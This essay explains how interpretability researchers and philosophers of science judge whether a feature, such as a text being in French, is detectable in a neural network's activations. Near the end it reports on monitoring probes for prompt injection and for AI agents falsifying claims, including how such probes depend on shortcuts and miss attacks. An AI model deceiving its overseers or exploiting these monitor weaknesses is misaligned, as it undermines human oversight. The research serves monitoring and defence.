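# What it means for a feature to be detectable inside a neural network

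## Features, activations and what there is to detect

A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Because programmers don't choose the weights, they can't readily say what the intermediate steps of the computation mean. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by searching for features, which are internal states that represent something, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph or the language of a text. They often report that they have detected a feature, but the meaning of such a report depends on how they define a feature and which instrument they use. An instrument here is any procedure that turns a network's internal numbers or its outputs into a reading.

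One example is the property of being written in French. Language models, the networks that predict the next piece of a text, continue French in French and English in English, so their computation must depend on the language of the input, or at least on properties that correlate with it. It is less obvious whether a particular part of the network represents French, and how anyone could tell.

### Layers, activations and directions

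A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. The model adds the outputs of both blocks to a running sum called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after layer *i* as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

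An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input at one position. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space, and *d* reaches several thousand in large models. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products, which gives a single number. If this number is high for French texts and low for other texts, it can be used to detect French.

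The linear representation hypothesis holds that such directions exist. Mikolov and colleagues (2013) found a forerunner of the idea in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the idea in the form that later work adopted. Each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and is present to some degree xᵢ, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all features. Only this sum has to be linear, so whether a text is in French can still depend on its letters in an arbitrarily complicated way. Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason to expect this arrangement. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if and only if the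 feature lies along a direction.

The evidence since then is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many properties for which researchers have found directions. For example, the last layer of LLaMA 2 7B has a direction for the change from an English word to its French translation, which is close to the property of being in French but not the same. The survey also lists exceptions, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle or the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. These cases count against the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some are, is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that is not a direction can be treated as an exception.

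Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one property and one set of data. An experiment on the board game Othello shows why the property must be specified. Nanda and colleagues used linear classifiers to try to read the board from the activations of a network trained on game records. The classifiers were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. If the researchers had tested only colour, they might well have concluded that the network did not store the board along directions at all.

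### Superposition

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, projecting onto one of those directions would return exactly the strength of its feature. But a space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* such directions, and a model that handles all the subjects and styles of human writing could presumably use far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of these nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *d*. However, they cause interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues argued that this is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they then seldom interfere with one another.

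Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks that compressed five artificial features into two numbers and then tried to recover them, with a final step (a ReLU) that sets negative values to zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

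A smaller case shows how superposition affects a reading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three features in a plane, whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Suppose they stand for "in French", "mentions a dog" and "is a question", with the vectors (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each vector's projection onto either of the others is −0.5. If each active feature has strength 1, the readings are as follows.

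| Active features | Activation | Reading for French | Reading for dog | Reading for question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog | (−½, √3/2) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French, dog | (½, √3/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| French, dog, question | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reading for French falls from 1 to 0.5 when the text also mentions a dog, even though the text is just as French. Shi and colleagues split any such reading into a signal from the target feature, cross-talk from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the one used for reading, and a residual from whatever else the activation contains. In the third row, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.5.

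Some of this damage can be repaired. If features are simply on or off, an instrument that reports French whenever the reading exceeds 0.25 is right for seven of the eight possible combinations. It does worse if strengths vary. With French at 1 and dog at 2, the reading for French is 0, the same as for an empty activation. A better instrument could still distinguish these cases using the other two readings, which are 1.5 and −1.5 here but 0 for an empty activation. In the fourth row, however, all three features are equally active and their vectors cancel. The activation is then identical to the one with no feature active, so no procedure applied to it can tell the two apart. An instrument may therefore miss a feature because the instrument is inadequate or because the activation lacks the information needed to detect it.

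Nobody has the full list of features in a trained network, so the sources of cross-talk are largely unknown. The feature directions are also estimates, whereas all three directions in the plane are known.

### Vehicle and content

So far "feature" has meant something inside the network, but much of the literature also uses the word for something in the input. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by the philosopher Iwan Williams, collects examples. An influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues describes features as things that weights connect, which puts them in the network, but also mentions "dog related features", which are parts of a picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input and occasionally for directions.

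*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the field adopt a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In the running example, the content is the condition of being in French, and the vehicle might be a direction in the twelfth layer. It is simplest to call the condition in the input a property and to keep "feature" for whatever inside the network represents it.

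That still leaves several candidates for the vehicle. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four in current interpretability work and set them against a neighbouring field, causal representation learning, which looks for the hidden factors in the world that produced the data. Applied to French, the rival uses come to this:

| "Feature" as | What the French feature would be |
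|---|---|
| Neuron | One unit of a layer, with high values on French text and low values on other text |
| Direction | A vector in activation space, usually spread over many neurons |
| Dictionary unit | One unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rebuilds the activations from a few active units |
| Circuit node | A component in the chain of computation that leads to an output, such as a French next word |
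| Property in the world | The text's being in French |

The neuron is the oldest candidate for the unit in a network that corresponds to a feature, but it lost favour when researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, but it is not the only possible cause. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles, one on each of two neurons, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, even though the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. Neurons can also still be useful units. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to singular and plural subjects, and that circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder units. To find neurons tied to particular languages,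 *Language Arithmetics* (2025) applies a simple method of counting how often each neuron is active on text in each language and keeping those whose activity falls almost wholly on one or two.

Finding the part of a network that carries a representation does not settle what it represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports French-specific units in many layers of a model. Those in layers 5, 8 and 9 respond to things like verb endings and basic function words, while those in layers 11 to 14 respond more to phrase boundaries and sentence structure. All of them correlate with French text, but each might represent something narrower than "this text is in French" that French texts happen to have. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, illustrates the general point with pictures in which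 a person sees an aeroplane but the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A set of examples shows which cases are grouped together, but usually more than one concept fits the group.

Researchers also disagree about how much the definition of a feature should include. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, seems too broad because it makes "French or about cars" as good a feature as "French". The second, any property that people understand, excludes anything a network has learned that people have not yet discovered. They preferred the third, with some hesitation. It counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably give it a neuron of its own, which they admitted is slightly circular. More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a feature as a geometric structure in activation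 space that should change the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. Joshi and colleagues require only a subspace, a direction or set of directions, and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. If the definition requires an effect on behaviour, a state with no such effect is not a feature, however accurately one can tell from it that the input is French.

### What "is the feature detectable?" can ask

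Even with the terms defined, the question of whether French is detectable in a network can mean three things. The first is whether the text is in French, which a reader can answer without examining the network. The second is whether the network has any internal state that represents French, which depends on what training produced and not on the text being processed. The third is whether that state, if it exists, is active during a given run.

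Even if a model has a state for French, that state may not match the language of the text. "Excellent dessert" is good French and good English, and the model may process it with the French state inactive. An English essay on Paris might activate it. A low reading on a French text could therefore mean that the network has no state for French, that the state exists but is inactive on this text, that it is active but hidden by cross-talk, or that the instrument is measuring along the wrong direction.

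Researchers can rarely check these possibilities separately, because they have labels only for the texts. They know which examples are in French, but they have no independent record of which runs contained an active French state. They have to infer that from the same readings whose reliability is in doubt.

There are four views on what counts as detecting a feature. On the philosophical account, a feature is detectable when some instrument gives reliably different readings depending on whether the property is present. Researchers who use probes call it detectable when a small classifier trained on activations can predict the property in new cases. Those who train sparse autoencoders test whether the feature appears as a unit in the dictionary that the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the activations. Those who use activation patching consider a feature established when replacing the state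 thought to represent it with one from another run changes the network's output in the expected way.

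## Detection as an instrument's different response to presence and absence

On the philosophical account, an instrument can detect a property under stated conditions if its readings differ reliably between cases where the property is present and otherwise similar cases where it is absent. This difference is the instrument's differential response to the property. For example, a smoke alarm sounds in a smoky room and stays silent in the same room when the air is clear. Philosophers developed the ideas behind the account for the senses and for experiments in physics, but it applies to any instrument, including those of interpretability researchers.

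A claim that a feature is detectable is incomplete unless it specifies the instrument, the conditions and the cases compared. For example, projecting activations onto a certain direction might separate French from English in news articles but not in text messages, or might fail to separate French from Italian. Such a result would support the claim that this projection distinguishes French from English in news articles, which is much narrower than the claim that French is detectable in the network.

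The claim must also specify whether the instrument responds to the language of the text, which researchers can check against their labels, or to an internal state that represents French, which they have to infer.

### Correlation and counterfactual dependence

A statistical version of the account requires only that the readings correlate with the property. For example, across some collection of texts, high readings go with French and low readings with other languages. A counterfactual version requires the reading to depend on the property. If the same text had not been in French, the reading would have been lower, and the researcher would have concluded that the text was not French.

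Suppose a researcher takes all the French texts from one website, which puts the same line of code at the top of every page. An instrument that responds only to this line separates the French texts from the others perfectly, so it passes the statistical test. But if one of those pages had been in English, the line would still have been there and the reading would have been the same, so the instrument detects the website rather than the language.

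The philosopher of science Jim Woodward defends a counterfactual version of this idea in *Data, Phenomena, and Reliability* (2000). He argues that evidence is an empirical relation, not a logical relation between statements, as philosophers have often assumed. This relation requires the right pattern of counterfactual dependence between the data and the conclusions that investigators reach. Even an excellent instrument therefore provides no evidence to a researcher who would have announced a detection whatever the instrument showed.

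*Data and Phenomena* (Woodward, 1989) retells an episode from the 1920s in which this dependence failed. Physicists in Vienna claimed that carbon atoms emitted protons when alpha particles struck them. Their evidence was tiny flashes on a screen, which three assistants counted through a microscope. James Chadwick, visiting from a rival group in Cambridge, removed the source of the particles without telling the assistants, and they went on reporting flashes. Researchers now call this kind of check a null baseline, meaning a run on a case known to lack the property.

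Counterfactual claims are hard to assess unless it is clear what change they describe. *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism* (Khalili, 2023) explains how Woodward's account of causation handles this. Nobody can alter the moon's gravitational pull, but Newton's theory specifies how the tides would change if the moon were heavier or further away, so the claim that the moon causes the tides has a clear meaning. Matthias Egg, whom Khalili also discusses, in effect applies the same requirement to detection. For Egg, modifying a detectable property must have a well-defined meaning. The property of being accurately described by quantum electrodynamics does not meet this requirement, since it is unclear how anyone could modify it or what they would then expect to observe. A text's property of being in French does meet it, because a translator can turn the text into English. For an internal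 state that represents French, the researcher would have to say which numbers in the activation should change, and to what.

The counterfactual version does not require a full theory of the instrument. In the 1989 paper, Woodward distinguishes phenomena, which are stable features of the world that theories are meant to explain, from data, which are what a recording device registers. Bubble chamber photographs, for example, were data for the weak neutral current, a kind of interaction between particles. The photographs also depended on the liquid in the chamber, the accelerator beam and the timing of the camera, and no theory predicted them in detail. According to Woodward, physicists could still show that the photographs were reliable evidence, just as people could find out when to trust their eyes long before anyone understood vision. Activations are data in this sense because they depend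 on the text's topic, style and much else, as well as its language.

### Hits and false alarms

An instrument rarely gives one fixed reading when a property is present and another when it is absent, because many other factors affect the readings. The standard way to describe this is signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to perception. Dołęga's *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* explains that the theory usually treats the readings in each condition as normally distributed, with the same spread in both. The distance between the two averages, written d′, measures the sensitivity of the instrument or observer. A separate criterion, or threshold, determines which readings count as a detection.

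Suppose that projecting activations onto some direction gives readings that average 2 for French texts and 0 for texts in other languages, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The averages are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2. A researcher reports French whenever the reading exceeds 1, which is one standard deviation below the French average and one above the other. If the readings in each group are normally distributed, the hit rate, the share of French texts reported as French, is about 84 per cent. The false-alarm rate, the share of other texts reported as French, is about 16 per cent.

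For any threshold *t*, the hit rate is Φ(2 − *t*) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−*t*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The last two columns below give the share of reports of French that are correct. This share also depends on how common French is among the texts.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct reports if half the texts are French | Correct reports if 1 text in 100 is French |
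|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 96% | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 99% | 54% |

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and hits. The readings are the same in every row, and only the researcher's conclusions change. The best threshold depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to remove every French text from a collection might choose 0, while someone who wants a few examples they can be sure of would choose 3. A high hit rate can also mislead when the property is rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are French, a threshold of 1 gives 84 correct reports and about 1,570 false alarms.

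The word "reliably" in the definition can therefore be misleading, because a reliable difference between groups is a much weaker result than the ability to classify a single case. If the French average were only 0.1, a study with 10,000 texts in each group would almost certainly find that the averages differed. But with the threshold halfway between them, the hit rate would be 52 per cent and the false-alarm rate 48 per cent, so a reading for one text would be nearly useless. A claim of detection should give both rates.

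A researcher can reduce error by averaging readings from different parts of each text. With four readings whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.5, and a threshold of 1 then gives about 98 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms. However, some of the variation in a network's readings comes from superposition, and those errors may not be independent. If a dog feature lowers the reading for French, it will do so throughout a text about dogs, so averaging over more of that text will not remove the error.

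### Information, similarity and success

Even at a threshold of 3, some reports of French are wrong, so on one well-known definition the readings in this example would carry no information that the text is French. Under that definition, which Fred Dretske gave in 1981 and Votsis (2025) quotes in *Grounded empiricism*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and the recipient's background knowledge *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone. Two overlapping normal distributions never meet this condition, because no finite reading can raise the probability to 1. In the example, a reading of *x* multiplies the odds that a text is French by e²ˣ⁻², so a reading of 3 multiplies them by about 55. This raises a probability of 50 per cent to 98 per cent, and a probability of 1 per cent to about 36 per cent.

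Votsis regards this strictness as the definition's main weakness. In his own version, an output gives a person information about a proposition if it raises the proposition's probability for that person and is not already derivable from what they know. This suits noisy instruments better, but it is very permissive. In the example, a reading of 1.1 counts, although it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Both definitions make information relative to a recipient. Someone who already knows that a text is French learns nothing about its language from the reading, though the instrument responds as it would for anyone else. Differential response does not depend on the recipient, so it is a better basis for describing what an instrument can do.

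Votsis also proposes two principles to explain why the senses deserve trust, and argues that scientific instruments can satisfy them too. The first, Principle M, requires that under some actual background conditions, similar targets are likely to produce similar outputs, and targets that are sufficiently dissimilar within a certain range are likely to produce dissimilar outputs. The second half is essential because an instrument that always gave the same reading would satisfy the first. M is restricted to a range because no instrument registers every difference. Votsis gives the example of electron microscope images of very thin slices of a chick embryo's cornea. Images of nearby slices closely resemble each other, while different structures within each image, such as nuclei and bundles of collagen, look different.

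M is close to the definition of differential response, but it leaves open the respect in which two targets are similar. A recipe and a contract, both in French, share little but their language. An instrument for French should give similar readings for these two, and different readings for a French recipe and its English translation. Votsis accepts that the relevant respects may vary between domains. To test for one property, then, a researcher has to specify the respect in advance.

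Principle T is that, other things being equal, the output must help its users to predict the world and interact with it successfully. Votsis adds this because nobody can compare an output with the thing itself without relying on observation, and success is the best available sign that the two match. He concedes that inaccurate output sometimes leads to success. For example, the instrument that recognises one website would keep predicting the language correctly as long as the French texts came from that website.

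Bas van Fraassen set a much stricter limit on what people can know through observation. As Votsis reports, he counts something as observable if there are circumstances in which humans would observe it with their unaided senses if it were present to them. By this definition, an atom is not observable, but a crater on Jupiter's moon Europa is, because a person could in principle travel there and look. In later work, van Fraassen accepted that the images instruments produce are observable but remained agnostic about whatever they are supposed to depict. Applied to a language model, this view would allow belief in the printed reading but not in an internal state that represents French.

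Votsis replies that the senses are credible because they satisfy M and T, and that it would be arbitrary to deny the same credibility to a microscope that also satisfies them. He adds that biological groups are a poor guide to sensory abilities, since bats and some mice and rats can hear ultrasound but many of the animals between them on the tree of life cannot. The differential-response account agrees with Votsis, because it treats the eye as one instrument among others. Van Fraassen's caution is still relevant in one respect, because researchers cannot look at a feature to check a reading of it, as a traveller to Europa could check what the telescope showed. They can only compare the reading with those from other instruments.

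### How far the detection extends

An instrument can detect something real without confirming everything people believe about it. *Realism in the Desert and in the Jungle* (Chakravartty, 2012) distinguishes detection properties, with which scientists have made significant causal contact, from auxiliary properties, which are the others a theory attributes to the same things. Fresnel's nineteenth-century equations described the intensity of light, which he took to be the intensity of a vibration in the aether, a medium physicists no longer believe in. Chakravartty counts the intensity as a detection property and the vibration as an auxiliary one. He recommends believing in detection properties and treating auxiliary properties as a guide to further research.

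When a reading separates French from English, researchers have similarly detected some internal difference that depends on the text. They may infer that this difference is the network's representation of French, which it would also use when translating or answering a question about France, but they have not detected this. Later experiments might confirm the inference, just as physicists eventually detected properties of the neutrino that had at first been only theoretical.

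Psillos (2012), in *Semirealism or Neo-Aristotelianism?*, doubts that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. It moves whenever scientists detect something new, so he thinks it is more pragmatic than epistemic. Detection is also a matter of degree, since most properties affect instruments only through long causal chains, with no clear point where a property stops being detectable. If philosophers call whatever survived a change of theory a detection property, the distinction becomes ad hoc. Psillos also argues that scientists often must interpret a theory before they can say which property they have detected.

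Chakravartty replies that the absence of any detection so far is a fact about the evidence and should weaken belief. He argues that the distinction is not ad hoc, because it predicts which parts of current theories will survive. He accepts that some detections are better than others but concludes only that people should believe in proportion to the evidence. This last reply is convincing, since 84 per cent hits with 16 per cent false alarms are better evidence than 52 with 48, even if there is no sharp line between them. Chakravartty also agrees that scientists start with an interpreted theory, but says they can then pick out its best-supported parts. That is harder in interpretability, where there is no established theory of what networks represent and the same readings may fit several descriptions.

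### Responses to a correlate

One objection is that this account makes detection too easy. An instrument that responds to something correlated with a property will give different readings when the property is present and when it is absent, so it will appear to detect the property. Suppose 90 per cent of the French texts in a collection contain letters such as é or ç, and 5 per cent of the English texts do. An instrument that responded only to these letters would have a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It would outperform the projection with a threshold of 1 on both measures without responding to French vocabulary or grammar.

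The phrase "otherwise similar" in the definition is meant to exclude such cases. To apply it, the researcher compares French texts that have no accents with English texts that contain words like "café". On these texts, the accent instrument labels every English text as French and misses every French one. The projection may or may not do better, and the result would help show what it responds to.

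Matching has limits. Two texts cannot differ only in language, because being in French partly means having French words and grammar. The researcher must decide which differences are part of the property and which are incidental, such as topic, length and source, and should be held constant. Each set of matched cases also rules out only the correlates it controls for. Comparing French and English recipes for the same dishes rules out topic as an explanation, but an instrument that responded to any Romance language would still pass. Adding Italian recipes would reveal the problem, because the instrument would respond to them too.

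Physicists face the same difficulty with what Woodward calls confounding factors, causes that produce data like those the phenomenon would produce. One solution is to find a combination of readings that only the phenomenon gives. Woodward describes how to distinguish protons, kaons and pions when all have the same momentum and therefore different speeds. A charged particle gives off light when it moves through a material faster than light does. With one counter full of water and another full of carbon dioxide at a suitable pressure, protons trigger neither counter, kaons trigger only the water counter and pions trigger both. The second counter is needed because kaons and pions both trigger the first. Similarly, combining an instrument that responds to all Romance languages with one that responds to French and English could single out French among the languages tested.

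Physicists can sometimes deal with a confounding factor without removing or measuring it. In a 1928 experiment on electron scattering, X-rays from the radium source knocked stray electrons out of the apparatus. The experimenters could not prevent this, but they had no reason to expect more stray electrons at one setting than at the other, so a difference between the two counts could still be informative. Similarly, if every activation in a layer contains some large fixed component, it will raise the readings for French and English equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.

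### Properties that always occur together

Matched cases are impossible to find if two properties always occur together. For example, a closed figure is a triangle exactly when it has three straight sides, so an instrument that responds to one of these properties must give the same readings as an instrument that responds to the other.

Elliott Sober described a machine with this problem in 1982, and *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall, 2022) examines it in detail. The machine takes pieces of wire and contains two detectors in series. The first passes on a wire only if it forms a closed figure with straight sides. The second passes on a straight-sided wire only if it has three angles. A triangular wire gets through both. Sober argued that the machine releases the wire because it is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it is one with three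 sides. Since the two properties differ in what they cause, he concluded that they are different properties, even though anything that has one must have the other.

The whole machine's output can't show whether it detects angles or sides, because it would release the same wires either way. Testing the second detector on its own can settle the question. If someone bypasses the first detector and gives the second a wire bent into four straight sides with a gap between its ends, the wire has three angles and the detector passes it. If they close the gap, the wire has four angles and the detector stops it. The wire has four sides in both cases, so the detector must respond to angles. Tracing how a property causes a reading can therefore distinguish between descriptions that fit the final readings equally well.

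Marshall argues that Sober's conclusion about properties does not follow. Once the wire is inside the second detector, only its three angles cause its release. Its closed shape and straight sides are as irrelevant at that stage as its colour. Marshall also denies that anyone can justify Sober's two claims about the earlier stage, when the wire is in the first detector. If he is right, being a triangle and being a three-sided figure may be the same property, and there would then be no difference for an instrument to detect. But Marshall does not dispute that the second detector responds to angles, so his criticism does not undermine using the causal route to find out what an instrument responds to.

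In practice, researchers mostly deal with properties that happen to occur together in the texts they have collected. They can then find or write texts that have one property without the other, such as a French text without accents or an English text from the French website. When the properties are too entangled for that, researchers could follow the example of Sober's machine and test the parts of the process separately, because they can read and change a neural network's intermediate numbers.

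### Better methods, different methods and Weber's bars

Even with careful matching, an unknown confounding factor may remain. Woodward offers two further tests that do not require identifying it. First, a real phenomenon should become clearer as researchers improve their methods and control for more sources of error. He mentions that in parapsychology, the supposed phenomena become harder to detect as the methods improve. Second, a real phenomenon should also show up with other methods whose errors have different causes.

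In the worked example, halving the noise doubles d′ from 2 to 4 if French texts produce higher readings on average. If the two averages are the same, d′ stays at 0 however much the noise falls, and any difference seen in a small sample should shrink as the sample grows. The test is less effective at ruling out a stable confounding factor, such as the accents in a text, because an instrument that detects accents would also give clearer readings as it improved. This test should therefore be used together with the other one.

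Agreement between methods helped establish the J/psi particle. Samuel Ting's group at Brookhaven had gathered months of data that suggested a new particle at an energy of 3.1 GeV, but he delayed the announcement to rule out errors. When a group at Stanford found the same signal with a different kind of accelerator, both groups announced it immediately. Khalili makes such agreement part of his criterion for what is real, requiring that a variety of independent detection methods provide evidence from which we can infer only the property in question. Independence is hard to achieve in interpretability. Two classifiers trained on the same French website may agree perfectly because both have learned to recognise the website.

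Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves failed both tests. General relativity predicts that massive moving bodies produce these waves, which affect matter only very weakly. In the late 1960s, Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large metal bar that would vibrate at the frequency he expected from events in space. Heat, sound and electromagnetic disturbances could also make the bar vibrate, and insulation could not block them all, so he installed a second bar far away because he expected a gravitational wave to affect both bars at once and most local disturbances to affect only one.

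The second bar reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Suppose local disturbances pushed each bar over its threshold in 1 per cent of all seconds. If the disturbances were independent, both bars would cross their thresholds together in 1 second out of 10,000, or about nine times a day, even without gravitational waves. To claim a detection, Weber had to show statistically that he had more coincidences than chance would produce.

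From 1969 Weber claimed that he had detected gravitational waves. Woodward lists the reasons almost all physicists came to reject the claim. Weber reported far more radiation than cosmological theories allowed, given the sensitivity of his apparatus. His critics suspected that he had reanalysed the data repeatedly until a signal appeared, a procedure that can find a signal in pure noise. Their suspicion grew when he reported gravitational waves in another group's data after misunderstanding how the two sets of recordings were synchronised. With the timing wrong, the data should have looked like noise. Several years of work on the apparatus did not make the signal clearer, and other groups with similar or more sensitive equipment found nothing.

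The misaligned recordings are especially damaging on the counterfactual version of the account, because they suggest that Weber would have reached the same conclusion without any waves. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, using the LIGO interferometers, but this doesn't support Weber's claim, because it gives no reason to think that the vibrations in his bars depended on such waves. As Woodward points out, some of those vibrations may never have a full explanation, but physicists could still reject Weber's claim because they had shown that his method was unreliable.

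## Probes: a feature is detectable if a classifier can read it from the activations

The standard based on probes is the closest of interpretability's working standards to the philosophical account. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, so it directly tests for a differential response. Researchers can measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate by scoring it on new texts. They don't have to decide beforehand whether a feature is a neuron, a direction or something else.

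For some purposes, a reliable reading may be enough. A company that wants to know when its AI model has just read an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions can use a reliable probe without knowing how the model represents attacks. Probes also add little computation, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already runs probes for hidden instructions across many of its products. They add that placing probes for other risks in front of larger classifiers has cut costs by more than a factor of ten.

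### Training a probe for French

The researcher first chooses texts, for example French texts with their English and Italian translations, so that topic and length stay roughly the same. The feature is then labeled present in the French texts and absent in the translations. These labels describe the text, not any state inside the network.

Next, the researcher runs every text through the network and records the activation **h** at one layer. The researcher can take **h** at the last token, where attention may have gathered information from the whole text, or average it over all the tokens. Averaging reduces noise, but an average can't distinguish a state that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns.

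The usual probe then computes

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here **w** contains one weight for each number in the activation, **w** · **h** is the projection onto that direction, and b is a constant. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so p, the probe's reading, can serve as an estimate of the probability that the text is in French. Training adjusts **w** and b to bring p close to 1 for the French texts and close to 0 for the others.

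In the earlier worked example, projections onto a direction averaged 2 for French texts and 0 for other texts, with a standard deviation of 1. If half the texts are French, the best probe along that direction is p = σ(2x − 2), where x is the projection and p is the probability that the text is French. The probe gives 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.98 when x is 3. If only 1 text in 100 is French, the constant should be about −6.6 instead of −2. A probe trained on equal numbers of French and other texts will therefore overestimate the probability of French when French is rare, but it will rank the texts in the same order as the corrected probe.

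Accuracy on the training texts means very little. If an activation has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe has 4,001 values to adjust, which is normally enough to separate 4,001 texts perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The researcher therefore scores the probe on texts held out of training, and keeps all the translations of a text on the same side of the split. The researcher also uses a separate set of texts to choose the layer, since the best of 40 layers on the test set will look better than it is.

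A common score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text in another language. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the worked example gives about 92 per cent. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it can hide poor performance at the threshold a monitor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified claims by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent.

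The probe's score should also be compared with a baseline. The weakest baseline always guesses the most common label. A stronger one is a classifier given only the text. For French, it might well match the probe, because activations can't contain more information about a text's language than the text does. A third baseline is the same kind of probe trained on activations from a network with random weights. If it does equally well, the original network's training may have contributed nothing to the result.

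### Texts of another kind

Held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts and share its incidental patterns, so a probe that only recognises the French website from the earlier example would pass. The researcher should therefore also test the probe on other kinds of text, such as text messages if the training texts were news articles, and on difficult cases such as French without accents.

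Kale and Vishwanath studied probes for hidden instructions in six open models, which acted as assistants in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. In the standard test, the negative examples were other moments in the same attacked conversations, which differed from the attacks in when they occurred and how much text the model had just read. A simple classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, and no data from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the test barely distinguished them from the simple classifier.

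Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in an attack-free conversation, and with a version that replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. In applications the probes had been trained on, the median standard probe raised a false alarm for 80 per cent of the attack-free moments and 98 per cent of the harmless notices. Adding such cases to the training data made the probes rely less on shortcuts, and the rates fell to 17 and 11 per cent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the improved probe caught only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text, against 95 per cent for the standard one.

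### When the probe learns the task

Even with well-chosen texts, a capable probe may succeed because of what it learns in its own training. For example, it might identify each word from the activations and memorise which words are French. It would then be accurate even if the network had no state that represented French.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag.

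| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

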